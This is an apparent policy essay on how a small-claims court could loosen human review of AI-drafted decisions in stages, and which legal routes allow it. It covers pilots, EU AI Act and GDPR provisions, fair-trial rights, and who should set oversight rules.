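
Overall accuracy can also hide failure in rare cases, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. If 3% of undisputed claims contained a defect that should stop the payment order, a system that approved every claim would be 97% accurate but miss every defective one.

The court must also decide in advance what it means by treating groups equally. It might require that tenants and landlords who deserve to win have the same chance of winning, and that those who deserve to lose have the same chance of losing. Or it might require that a decision for a tenant be correct as often as a decision for a landlord. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a model generally cannot satisfy both kinds of requirement when the underlying rates differ between groups. If the court chose after seeing the results, it could pick whichever measure made the system look fair.

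### Triggers for the small-claims court

The triggers below could accompany the model clause. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real court would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Direction | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months since the last review | Either | The rule-maker reconsiders the standard and publishes its reasons |
| A serious error that could recur in similar claims | Tightening | The court suspends drafts for those claims while the audit body investigates |
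| Twelve or more wrong drafts in a quarterly sample of 250 | Tightening | The audit body looks for the cause and can suspend the system for 90 days |
| Judges do worse than last year on claims decided without AI | Tightening, or a different check | The court gives judges more practice and reconsiders who does the checking |
| An update changes the winner in more than 5 of 500 old files | Either | The audit body tests the new version before the court uses it |
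| Judges spend less than half the required time on contested claims | Tightening | The rule-maker treats the system as more autonomous and reviews the safeguards |
| The court adds a new type of claim, or total use grows by a quarter | Tightening | The audit body tests the new type or checks a larger sample |
| A lighter standard passes the non-inferiority test overall and for each group | Loosening | The rule-maker considers a staged trial |

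None of these results could justify removing the judge from claims that paragraph 2 of the clause reserves for a human judge. A lower error rate cannot resolve the objections based on legal authority, independence, answerability, dignity, role reversal or the right to a human judge, however low it gets.

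## Trying a changed standard on a limited class of cases

A court can learn how a lighter standard works only by applying it to real people's cases. A staged pilot limits the potential harm by starting with a narrow class of claims and removing one human check at a time. The audit body should be able to return the pilot to the previous stage immediately, but only the rule-maker should be able to advance it, because the people running a pilot usually want it to succeed.

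### Removing one check at a time

In the first stage of the trial, the AI drafts a decision in every claim, the judge decides without seeing the draft, and a panel later grades both decisions without knowing which is which. The court learns how often the AI and the judges go wrong on the same live claims, which takes about half as many claims as comparing two separate groups. The drafts don't change anyone's result, so the main danger is a leak of the parties' documents. The public should know that the drafts exist. Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge who argues in *Beyond chatbots* for open evaluation of AI in the state's courts, warns that secrecy magnifies people's fears about AI. If the AI does clearly worse than the judges on some type of claim, that type leaves the trial until the supplier has fixed the problem.

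The court can't learn how judges will react to drafts until judges see them. In the next stage, a judge reviews every draft before it binds anyone, while a random group of claims still goes to judges without a draft. The court can then see whether drafts improve decisions and how much time they save. Judges may adopt mistakes from the drafts that they would not have made alone. If decisions made with drafts turn out worse, the court should go back to hiding the drafts from judges.

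The court should also find out why decisions under the changed standard were worse. If the drafts contained too many errors, the system isn't ready. If the drafts were mostly right and the judges' changes made them worse, the problem is the review, not the AI, and a rule-maker could reasonably consider relaxing the review requirement further instead of restoring the old one. That would be uncomfortable to defend in public, but it follows from the break-even formula.

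In the next stage of the trial, the AI's decision binds the parties as soon as it is issued, and a judge reviews it within a fixed time. This is AI adjudication, so the court needs legal permission first. The court learns how often a judge would have stopped a decision and how people respond to one that no judge has approved. A tenant who wrongly loses may borrow €400 to pay that same afternoon, before the review. Suspending enforcement until the review is over would keep bailiffs away, but it would not prevent the loan. Judges may also hesitate to reverse a decision that has already been issued, because they would have to tell the winning party that it has lost. The trial should go back to having judges review decisions before they are issued if judges reverse more than an agreed share, if reviews run late, or if someone suffers a loss that a reversal can't repair.

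In the last stage, judges check a random sample and decide afresh any claim in which a party asks for a judge. Most wrong decisions now stand unless the loser notices and asks. Suppose the court samples one contested decision in eight, a share $a$ of the people who wrongly lose ask for a judge, and judges correct every error that reaches them. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of claims, the share of decisions that stay wrong is

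$$e \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times (1-a)$$

This stays within the 1% that the small-claims court tolerates if the AI is wrong in at most 1.9% of claims when 40% of the wronged parties ask for a judge, or in at most 1.4% when 20% do. The court can estimate $a$ from the share of wrong decisions in its sample where the losing party had already asked for a judge. If hardly any had, or if tenants had asked much less often than landlords, judges should go back to reviewing every decision.

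### The same sequence in medicine

A health regulator could loosen oversight of a medical AI system in much the same order. Suppose it lets a system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

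Courts could copy the short list. For example, the small-claims system might at first have only three options: order payment of the full invoice, dismiss the claim, or send it to a judge. Courts should be more careful about copying the thresholds, which are counts of patients. A system could handle 100 cases without a serious error even if its true rate of serious errors were about 3%, so a court should base its decision to move forward on the system's results rather than on the number of claims handled.

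Later review is also safer for acne patients than for litigants. A patient takes the risk personally, whereas a court decision binds an opponent too. The patient can see within weeks whether the treatment is working and go to a doctor if it isn't, but a tenant who wrongly loses a deposit has no similar way to tell that the decision was wrong.

### What Estonia automates

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* denies that the public sector ever had a project to build the robot judge that the country is reputed to have built, and calls the 2019 *Wired* article on the subject misleading. Estonia does have a fast procedure for debts of up to €8,000, mostly contractual, described in the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*. The creditor files a short electronic description of the claim and the evidence, without attaching documents. The court sends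 the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor then has 15 days to object, or 30 if abroad, and need not give reasons. An objection normally moves the case into ordinary proceedings. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court orders payment.

According to the European e-Justice Portal, an information system automatically creates every court document in this procedure, including the decision. IDEAL, a guide to debt enforcement, explains that a judge, an assistant judge or the system itself can issue the order. Estonia therefore lets a machine issue binding orders. But the order follows from a completed form and the debtor's silence, and the procedure doesn't involve weighing the two sides' evidence. This makes it a good precedent for the small-claims court's 12,000 undisputed claims, but not for the 8,000 contested ones.

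Even this limited automation caused trouble. Kalamees and Sein (2020) observe that the procedure often lets creditors succeed with claims based on unfair contract terms. Estonian courts later agreed to stop processing payday-loan claims this way for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Courts must by law check whether the lender lent responsibly, but the fast procedure gives them no evidence for doing so. The software worked as intended, but it was a mistake to assume that undisputed claims need no examination.

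The courts' response is a useful model for testing a changed standard. They returned one class of claims to fuller examination and left the rest of the procedure in place.

### Which cases to start with

*Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025) proposes sorting civil cases by value and complexity. In simple, low-value disputes, AI would draft the whole decision under a judge's supervision unless a party objected. In high-value or complex disputes, both parties would have to agree, and a judge would first consider the sum at stake, the sensitivity of the issues, the difficulty of the legal reasoning and how unusual the dispute was. If AI then drafted the whole decision, the losing party could ask another judge of the same court to review serious errors before any ordinary appeal. Deputat doesn't propose a value threshold, but points to existing simplified procedures with limits of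 £5,000 in Scotland and €5,000 for the European Small Claims Procedure. In all of these cases, a judge would check the text before issuing it, so even the lightest arrangement would still require full review.

A monetary threshold is easy to apply but measures the harm of a mistake poorly. A €600 deposit may be a month's rent for a tenant, while a large company would barely notice losing €5,000. Claimants can also adjust their claims to fit the threshold, so someone owed €1,050 may ask for €1,000 if that gets a decision in two days. Complexity is a better guide in principle, but somebody has to read the file to assess it, and a claim may look simple only because the summary leaves out a tenant's photographs.

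Courts may also want to start with repetitive cases, which probably suit AI because they resemble one another. Taiwan has piloted a system that drafts complete rulings in cases of drink-driving and assisting fraud, according to News Arena India's *AI shouldn’t be used to decide even ‘simple’ court cases* (2026). But a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrong invoice, even in a repetitive case.

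The small-claims court should start with claims it can decide from documents, where it can undo a mistake by returning money. Disputes between companies over unpaid invoices fit well, and the objections about dignity are weakest there. But good results with companies won't show how the system treats a tenant who writes their own defence. The court should therefore begin each new type of claim with unseen drafts, however well the last type went.

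### The AI arbitrator

Private arbitration seems a natural place to try a changed standard, because the parties choose their own procedure. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for small construction disputes was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards.

In the process Feiner describes in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the system summarises the case and the parties comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reads both and confirms or edits the list of issues to decide. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator edits and signs. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so they can point out a missing document but cannot correct a bad inference in the analysis.

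A bad inference is also hard to correct afterwards. US courts can set an award aside if an arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but they generally can't examine the reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Arbitration therefore offers strong consent but weak appeal, and a court testing a changed standard would need both consent and a stronger right of appeal to do so safely.

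The published results reveal little about accuracy. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation by the association's technology chief, explains that the association tested the system on completed cases before launch and aimed for parity with humans. The association also told Feiner that arbitrators disagree with the system about as often as they disagree with one another. It advertises "early results" of decisions 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. But the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they can't originally have been results from real disputes.

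The system had one case in early 2026, according to Bridget McCormack, who then led the association, in the interview *The surprising case for AI judges*. By March it had not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay in favour of the experiment, answers the worry about rubber-stamping by predicting that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know the experiment matters. If they are, the experiment will overstate how well people review AI drafts once the novelty has worn off. A court should compare results from the first and last months of each stage, and should distrust a good result that came mostly from the first months.

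### Consent, appeal and the queue

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat proposes letting the parties in minor cases agree to an AI judge, with a right of appeal to a human one. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". The right of appeal does more for accuracy than consent does, because the parties consent before they know whether the decision will be wrong.

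If both sides must consent, the trial may get very few cases. Suppose that 40% of litigants would agree and that each side decides independently. Both would agree in only 16% of the court's contested claims, or 1,280 a year. Litigants who agree may also have simpler disputes than those who refuse. Deputat's rule for low-value claims, under which AI goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, would produce many more cases, but it treats people who never opened the letter as willing. That is tolerable while a judge still approves every draft, but both parties should have to consent before a decision can bind anyone without a judge's approval.

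Sophisticated litigants can also use consent to their advantage. The American Arbitration Association now sells a simulator that predicts an outcome from one party's submission. A company with a similar tool could accept the AI route only when the prediction was favourable, while a tenant without one would have to guess. To limit this, the court could ask frequent litigants to accept or refuse the AI route for all their claims in a given period, before they know what those claims will be.

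A long wait for a judge pushes claimants towards the AI route, but it gives a defendant who owes the money a reason to refuse it. McCormack makes a similar point about insurers, some of which like to hold on to their money and don't mind a slow process. When the wait is years long, a party's consent may therefore depend more on whether it gains from delay than on whether it trusts AI.

The court can make consent freer by letting claimants keep their place in the queue for a judge while they try the AI route, so that anyone who dislikes the result sees a judge no later than if they had refused. The court should also guarantee a judge within, say, 60 days to anyone who declines, and stop enrolling claimants in the trial whenever it misses that limit. If far fewer claimants agree when the wait is short, most of those who agree when it is long are probably doing so to escape the queue.

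A generous right to a fresh decision by a judge need not overload the court. The model clause allots 4,000 hours to contested claims. If each fresh decision takes an hour, parties would have to request one in half of those claims to use up that time.

### Two-tier justice

An article in News Arena India objects to starting with simple cases. It argues that calling a case simple is itself a human judgment, and that a benefits or compensation claim that looks routine on paper can matter enormously to the person who brings it. If some people got a human judge and others got a machine, it argues, only the first group would be exercising their right to a fair hearing. The article adds that the court may not save time, because people who distrust automated decisions will appeal.

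Defenders of trying a changed standard reply that delay also denies people justice. Schwartz handles about 930 civil cases with a third of one research attorney's time, while a federal judge has roughly 350 cases and several clerks. McCormack told Feiner that lawyers are too expensive for most smaller American businesses, and that a single dispute can ruin them. A right to a human decision doesn't help a claimant who gives up before reaching a judge.

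That reply justifies reducing delay, but not necessarily by using AI. Governments could appoint more judges, which Schwartz also wants. The reply also supports offering people an AI decision much more strongly than imposing one. If the losing party can reach a judge quickly, both groups have access to the same judges, although one group has to ask. If they can't, the objection is right, even if the AI becomes more accurate.

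Courts that first try a changed standard on the smallest claims will tend to experiment on people with little money. Starting with disputes between companies puts the early risk on litigants who can better absorb a loss.

### A trial for the small-claims court

Suppose that 2,500 of the court's 8,000 contested claims each year are invoice disputes between companies, and that a judge can decide them on documents alone. The trial below uses only these claims. The thresholds are illustrative.

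| Stage | Length | Goes forward if | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen drafts | 6 months | The AI's error rate is within an agreed margin of the judges' | The AI does clearly worse on some type of invoice claim, which then leaves the trial |
| A judge reviews every draft, in a random half of the claims | 12 months | Decisions with drafts are no worse than decisions without them, within the margin, and take less time | Decisions with drafts are worse |
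| A judge reviews within 14 days of issue, if both companies agreed | 12 months | The audit panel finds at most 1.4% of decisions wrong before review | Judges reverse more than 5% in a quarter, reviews run late, or a company suffers a loss that the court can't repair |
| Judges check one decision in eight and decide any claim in which a party asks | 12 months, after which the exemption expires | The rule-maker renews it | The quarterly audit raises an alarm, or few of the companies that wrongly lost had asked for a judge |

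If 3% of these drafts are wrong, as in the model clause's example, the trial would never reach the last stage. That outcome is reasonable, because the court would still have learned whether drafts help its judges and could try again with a better system.

The supplier will probably replace the model several times in three and a half years. The trial would never finish if it restarted each time, but results from one version may not hold for the next. The court should therefore run every update on the same 500 old files. If too many results change, the new version should go back to producing unseen drafts while the old one stays in use.

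Undisputed claims need a separate pilot because they carry a different risk. The court could automatically issue payment orders in claims between companies and let defendants object late without giving reasons. The pilot should exclude consumer credit and any other claim in which the law requires a judge to check something the defendant has not raised. A rise in late objections from companies that never received the papers would be a reason to require a judge's approval again.

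The trial will take more time than it saves. Grading the unseen drafts and the judges' own decisions takes about 1,250 hours at half an hour each. If both companies agree in half of the claims, the last stage covers 1,250 claims a year, which would take judges 625 hours to review in full. Reviewing only a sample would take about 80 hours and, if a party asked for a judge in 15% of claims, fresh decisions would take about 190 more. The court would save about 360 hours a year, less than a quarter of one judge's working time.

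## Choosing the legal route for changing the rule

A rule-maker has to find the quickest route that has the legal authority to make the change. A court could shorten the reading time for contested claims by sending its judges a new instruction. The later stages of the small-claims trial need legal permission that a court usually cannot give itself, and abolishing the right to reach a human judge might take a treaty.

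Requirements that guard against AI's errors should be easy to revise, because each new model can change the facts they are based on. Requirements that protect dignity, independence or access to a judge should be harder to revise, because a court with a long backlog could otherwise drop them under short-term pressure. A rule-maker could therefore put the 30-minute reading time in guidance and the right to reach a judge in legislation or a constitution. The existing frameworks mostly divide requirements differently.

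### Rules that judges make for themselves

Guidance from senior judges is the quickest route. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its first AI guidance in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), and replaced that version six months later. The Lady Chief Justice, the Master of the Rolls, the Senior President of Tribunals and the lead AI judge put their names to the announcement of the latest version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which applies to judges and to their clerks, assistants and legal advisers.

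The rule that a judge must approve every AI output comes from the judiciary's position statement of October 2026, so senior judges could revise it without asking Parliament. They might, for example, let trained staff check transcripts and require a judge's approval only for the output of tools that analyse evidence. But guidance cannot set aside a statute or give legal force to a decision that no judge has made. This route also lets judges drop a safeguard as quickly as they adopted it.

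The steering group under the lead AI judge has considerable power over which tools the courts use. According to the passage Legal Cheek quotes, it is "the sole route for oversight" of their development, piloting and deployment, and people can also take concerns to it. Rose reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. This arrangement makes it hard for a ministry or a single court to introduce a tool on its own. It also means the group will hear complaints about tools it approved.

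India's draft regulations are a more formal version of the same route. The Supreme Court's own AI Committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the digital court*. Regulation 57 requires the committee to review them periodically, or whenever significant developments in AI, new legislation or practical experience make it necessary. High Courts must supply data and case studies. The draft does not define "significant". US agencies have also conducted reviews less reliably when the law required them "periodically" than when it set a fixed interval.

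Regulation 56 offers a faster way to change the rules for one court or one AI system. A Chief Justice can relax or modify most provisions by giving written reasons, and could use this power to let a proven system go longer than a year between audits. A Chief Justice cannot use it to lift the prohibitions in regulation 20, which include a ban on adjudication without a human in the loop, or to violate the draft's general principles, such as human primacy.

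The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would allow the frequency of audits to change but would permanently require a human in the loop. This is partly the wrong way round, because if AI improves while judges lose practice, a court may need more auditing and less case-by-case review. Regulation 20 even rules out modification "by any authority", which is hard to reconcile with a duty to review the regulations as AI develops. The phrase probably binds only authorities acting under the regulations, not whoever can issue new ones, but the draft should make that clear. The draft's procedure for controlled testing would also allow only the first stage of the small-claims trial, because it forbids courts to use test outputs in real decisions.

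### Adjusting oversight under the AI Act as it stands

Suppose the small-claims court is in an EU member state, and its audits show that judges no longer need to read every undisputed file. The AI Act as it stands would probably let the court move from approving every draft to checking a sample, provided that trained people monitored the system and could stop it or override any decision. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and nothing in Article 14 requires a judge to approve each of a court system's outputs. The Act would still require some human oversight, however low the error rate.

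The AI system's provider has a lot of influence over changes to the oversight rule. Under Article 14(3), the provider builds oversight measures into the system, identifies measures for the court to carry out, or both. Article 26 obliges the court to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions call for a judge to check each draft, the provider has to revise them before the court can check fewer drafts.

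A supplier may be too willing to relax its oversight instructions, because lighter checking makes its product cheaper to use. Or it may be too reluctant, because instructions that demand constant checking help it blame the judge when something goes wrong. The court could deal with both problems by including a contract term that requires the supplier to base its instructions on evidence the audit body has examined.

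Courts have not yet had to decide how broadly to read Article 14(3), since the duty does not apply to them until December 2027. Guidelines from the European Commission could reduce the uncertainty. The Act already required the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the task to Article 26. The Commission must involve the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but it does not need a vote in the European Parliament. It could publish an example in which a court checks a sample of payment orders. A court that relied on the example would still bear some legal risk, because guidelines don't bind the judges who interpret the Act.

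Harmonised standards carry more weight because the law presumes that a system which meets them complies with the requirements they cover. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. A standard could specify how to test whether reviewers catch planted errors. However, the people who write standards come largely from industry and may know little about how judges work.

Standards have not been quick either. The Commission requested them in 2023, and their delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules for courts by 16 months. The postponement became law in about eight months, so legislation was faster in this case, although standards are supposed to be the faster route.

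### Delegated acts

A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Article 97 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, lists every provision that gives the Commission this power, and Article 14 is not among them.

Changing Article 14 for courts requires legislation. Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit Articles 9 to 15 where other EU law gives equivalent protection, but only for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. That power does not cover a court's system, which is high-risk because of what the court uses it for.

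The Commission can, however, change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III under the conditions in Article 7, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. To add or modify a use, the Commission must find that the systems belong to one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. To remove one, it must find that the systems no longer pose significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

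Removing a use of AI from the high-risk list ends every high-risk duty for that use. If the Commission removed the drafting of small-claims decisions, the duty of human oversight would disappear along with the duties on testing, documentation, logs and accuracy. The court would also lose its duties to monitor the system and to tell the parties about it. If audits had shown that the AI was good but that the judges' review was adding errors, the sensible response would be to reduce the review and keep the audits. Removal would instead end the legal duty to carry out either one.

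The criteria for assessing risk create another difficulty, because the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it. A court whose judges still approve every draft can therefore make a good case for removal, but removal would end the EU duty that helps keep those judges involved. A court whose judges now check only a sample of drafts would look riskier on these criteria, even if it had much better evidence that its system was safe.

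Another criterion is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. The Commission must not treat outcomes that harm fundamental rights as easily reversible. A court could order a refund of a tenant's deposit, but the outcome might still not count as easily reversible if the tenant had not received a fair hearing.

The Commission could make a narrower change by using Article 6(6) to add an exception, like the existing ones for preparatory and narrow procedural tasks. It would need concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. An exception written for undisputed payment orders would also have to be safe for recruitment and border control, because these exceptions apply to the whole of Annex III. A system that qualified would be exempt from nearly all the high-risk duties at once.

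### What the first annual review examined

Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending. The first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

The report's threshold for amending the high-risk list is a demonstrable risk comparable to that of the uses already on it, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". On this view, the release of a much better model does not justify changing how the Act classifies court tools unless someone shows that the risk is different. This principle is sound for loosening the rules as well as tightening them, because a new and impressive model may not have been tested on tenancy claims.

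The Commission gathered evidence by consulting the member states through the AI Board, holding a public consultation and studying records of harm. The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. Companies sent 150 of the responses and civil society groups sent 56.

The records of harm came mainly from an OECD database that uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from media coverage. It recorded 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025, almost half of which fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% of all the incidents more closely, and a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to the areas covered by the high-risk list.

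The Commission proposed no change to that list. About a fifth of respondents wanted additions, while most did not support removing anything. Many member states saw no need for amendments and generally thought it premature to change rules that did not yet apply. The Commission decided to monitor several uses, including AI in debt collection and enforcement, which could affect people who lose in the small-claims court. Its most definite finding was that the Act's prohibited practices did not include AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

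The review asked which uses belong on the lists, not whether human oversight works, and no court yet had to comply with Article 14. The same method would not show later whether oversight works. A news story may show that an AI error harmed someone, but it won't show how many other errors reviewers corrected or how many correct outputs they wrongly changed, so nobody could calculate a detection rate or a wrongful override rate from a database of such stories. A wrongly decided deposit claim would seldom be recorded there, and the European Commission warns that the records are incomplete and often too brief to classify.

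### Amending the Act

The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the full timetable of reviews. The main dates are these.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year while its power to adopt delegated acts lasts, at first until August 2029 | The lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to widen the areas in Annex III, change the transparency duties or improve supervision |
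| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement of the Act |

The 2029 evaluation is the natural time to assess whether Article 14 works, although Article 112 does not mention human oversight. By then, the high-risk duties will have applied to courts for only 20 months. The Omnibus gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply if they were already using a system before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. Some courts may therefore have no experience of Article 14 to report when the Commission evaluates it.

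The small-claims court's audit body can send its findings to the Commission without being asked, because Article 112 requires the Commission to take account of findings from "other relevant bodies or sources". Good figures on how often judges correct AI drafts would be more useful than further news stories.

The Commission can also propose amendments at any time. It proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. This took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The legislators had a strong reason to hurry because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August.

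Practical and political pressures drove the amendment. The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were late, and weakened the general duty on AI literacy after businesses complained about the cost of compliance. Organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires trained and competent overseers for high-risk systems. The spread of "nudification" apps led to a new prohibition. The annual review had identified the lack of one, but it came out less than four weeks before Parliament adopted its position, so it is unlikely to have prompted the change.

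The Omnibus recitals cite no evidence on how well people oversee AI, and the legislators did not change Article 14. Good data alone may not bring about an amendment, so a rule-maker may have to wait until legislators reopen the law for a more urgent reason.

A change to Article 14 may take much longer than the eight months the Omnibus took. If the Commission attached a proposal to its 2029 evaluation, the change would take effect in spring 2030 at the Omnibus's pace, or in late 2032 at the original Act's. The supplier might have replaced its model ten times by then. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the purpose and minimum conditions of oversight into the law, and leaving reading times, error rates and sample sizes to rules that courts can revise.

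Even if the Act were amended, introducing AI adjudication would usually require a national legislature to give the system's decisions legal force, as Estonian law does for automated payment orders.

### Limits that an amendment would leave in place

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A binding court order has legal effects. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents.

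The small-claims court should rely on a law that authorises its decisions. Consent is a weaker basis because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and an individual is rarely on equal terms with a court. The trial's requirement that both parties agree would still be a useful safeguard within that law. Another reason to begin with companies is that Article 22 protects only individuals, including sole traders, so two companies in a dispute over an invoice have no rights under it.

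A token human role may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If judges signed nearly every AI draft unread, a litigant could argue that producing the drafts was also automated decision-making. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025, so a rule-maker should check which wording is in force.

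The right to a fair trial is a firmer limit because ordinary EU legislation cannot override it. It is in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, and in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, fairness depends on the circumstances of each case. This leaves room for lighter checking of an invoice claim than of an eviction.

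The organisation's guidance on AI is firmer on some points. States should ensure human oversight of decision-making, and the parties should know what part an AI system played in their case. Courts must not save time by denying a party the chance to answer the evidence.

People must also be able to reach a court in practice. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because France's Court of Cassation had ignored the practical obstacles a litigant faced in using an electronic filing platform. The small-claims court might also violate Article 6 if the losing party could ask for a judge only through a faulty web form, so it should accept requests on paper too.

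If courts read Article 6 as guaranteeing access to a human judge, removing that access altogether might require an amendment to the Convention, which every member state would have to ratify. Protocol 15, which among other changes shortened the deadline for applying to the Court from six months to four, opened for signature in 2013 and took eight years to enter into force. National constitutions can be another obstacle. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and amending it takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

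The same slowness is also a reason to be careful about adding a right to a human judge. If a treaty required a judge to confirm every decision, and confirmation turned out to add errors, states would find it very hard to remove the requirement. A right to reach a human judge on request would be less likely to become outdated.

### Routes for the small-claims court

The table matches changes that the small-claims court might want with the quickest route that could make them. The times are rough estimates.

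| Change | Route | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system after a serious error | Decision of the court or its audit body | Same day | The court needs judges who can take over |
| Cut the reading time for contested claims from 30 minutes to 20 | Judicial guidance | Weeks or months | The supplier's instructions must allow it |
| Issue undisputed payment orders between companies without a judge's approval | National legislation, with lighter oversight under Article 14(3) | Months or years | Companies must be able to reach a judge |
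| Do the same for claims against individuals | National legislation with safeguards | Months or years | GDPR Article 22, and checks that consumer law requires |
| Free a court task from all high-risk duties | Delegated act | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | The Commission must find no significant risk |
| Exempt courts from Article 14 but keep the duties on testing and logs | EU legislation | Eight months to more than three years | Fair-trial rights still apply |
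| End access to a human judge | Treaty change, and in some countries constitutional change | Perhaps a decade | Nearly all the reasons that do not depend on AI's performance |

Some of these changes need more than one route. To stop approving payment orders individually, for example, the court would need a national law, revised instructions from its supplier and new guidance for its judges. It should start with the national law, because the others are pointless without it.

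### Who should decide

Judges understand the work better than anyone else who might write the rule. They know which errors are easy to miss in a lease and how long it takes to read a disorganized file. But a rule on human oversight also defines their own role. If tests showed that their review was adding errors, judges would need unusual detachment to publish the result and act on it. Their self-interest could also favor looser oversight, since an overloaded judge may welcome drafts that need only a signature.

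Governments have a different interest, which is clearing cases faster. *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) describes AI pilots that the UK's Ministry of Justice announced for the Crown Court, where the backlog had passed 80,000 cases. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy presented the tools as a way to cut backlogs and deliver swifter justice. These aims are reasonable for a minister, but they favour rules that save time. Governments are also parties to many cases, and Article 6 requires a tribunal to be independent of both the executive and the parties. A ministry that set the level of review, or chose when to update the model, could influence decisions in its own disputes.

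The executive can still have a role. It usually pays for court technology, and the English judiciary's position statement guides senior judges in working with the ministry and the courts service on AI. The danger is in giving the executive control over how judges review cases or over the system that drafts their decisions.

Outside supervision of courts is limited for similar reasons. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, but left systems for the administration of justice to national authorities. The AI Act forbids those authorities from interfering with courts' judicial work. This protects judicial independence but makes it harder for anyone outside the judiciary to find out whether judges read the drafts they sign.

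Under India's draft, an Apex Body of judges and outsiders would set and revise minimum standards for AI in courts. Six of its twelve or more members would be judges, one would come from the government's technology ministry, and the rest would include experts in finance and cybersecurity and at least one advocate. The draft reserves no seat for litigants. The Chief Justice would nominate at least ten of the twelve, so the body would be well protected from the government but not very independent of the senior judiciary.

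A legislature is best suited to decide whether AI may make binding decisions about people at all, because that question concerns legal authority and people's rights rather than error rates. It is poorly suited to setting reading times or sample sizes. For the small-claims court, the legislature could decide which types of claim AI may decide and guarantee access to a judge. Within those limits, a council made up mostly of judges, with other members representing tenants, consumers and small businesses, could set the amount of review. The ministry could advise on cost but would have no vote.

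The audit body would measure the results and publish them without needing the council's permission. If the results showed that judges' review was adding errors and the council kept the review anyway, the council would have to publish its reasons within three months. It might have good ones, such as wanting a named judge to answer for each decision. The legislature could then decide whether those reasons justified the extra errors.
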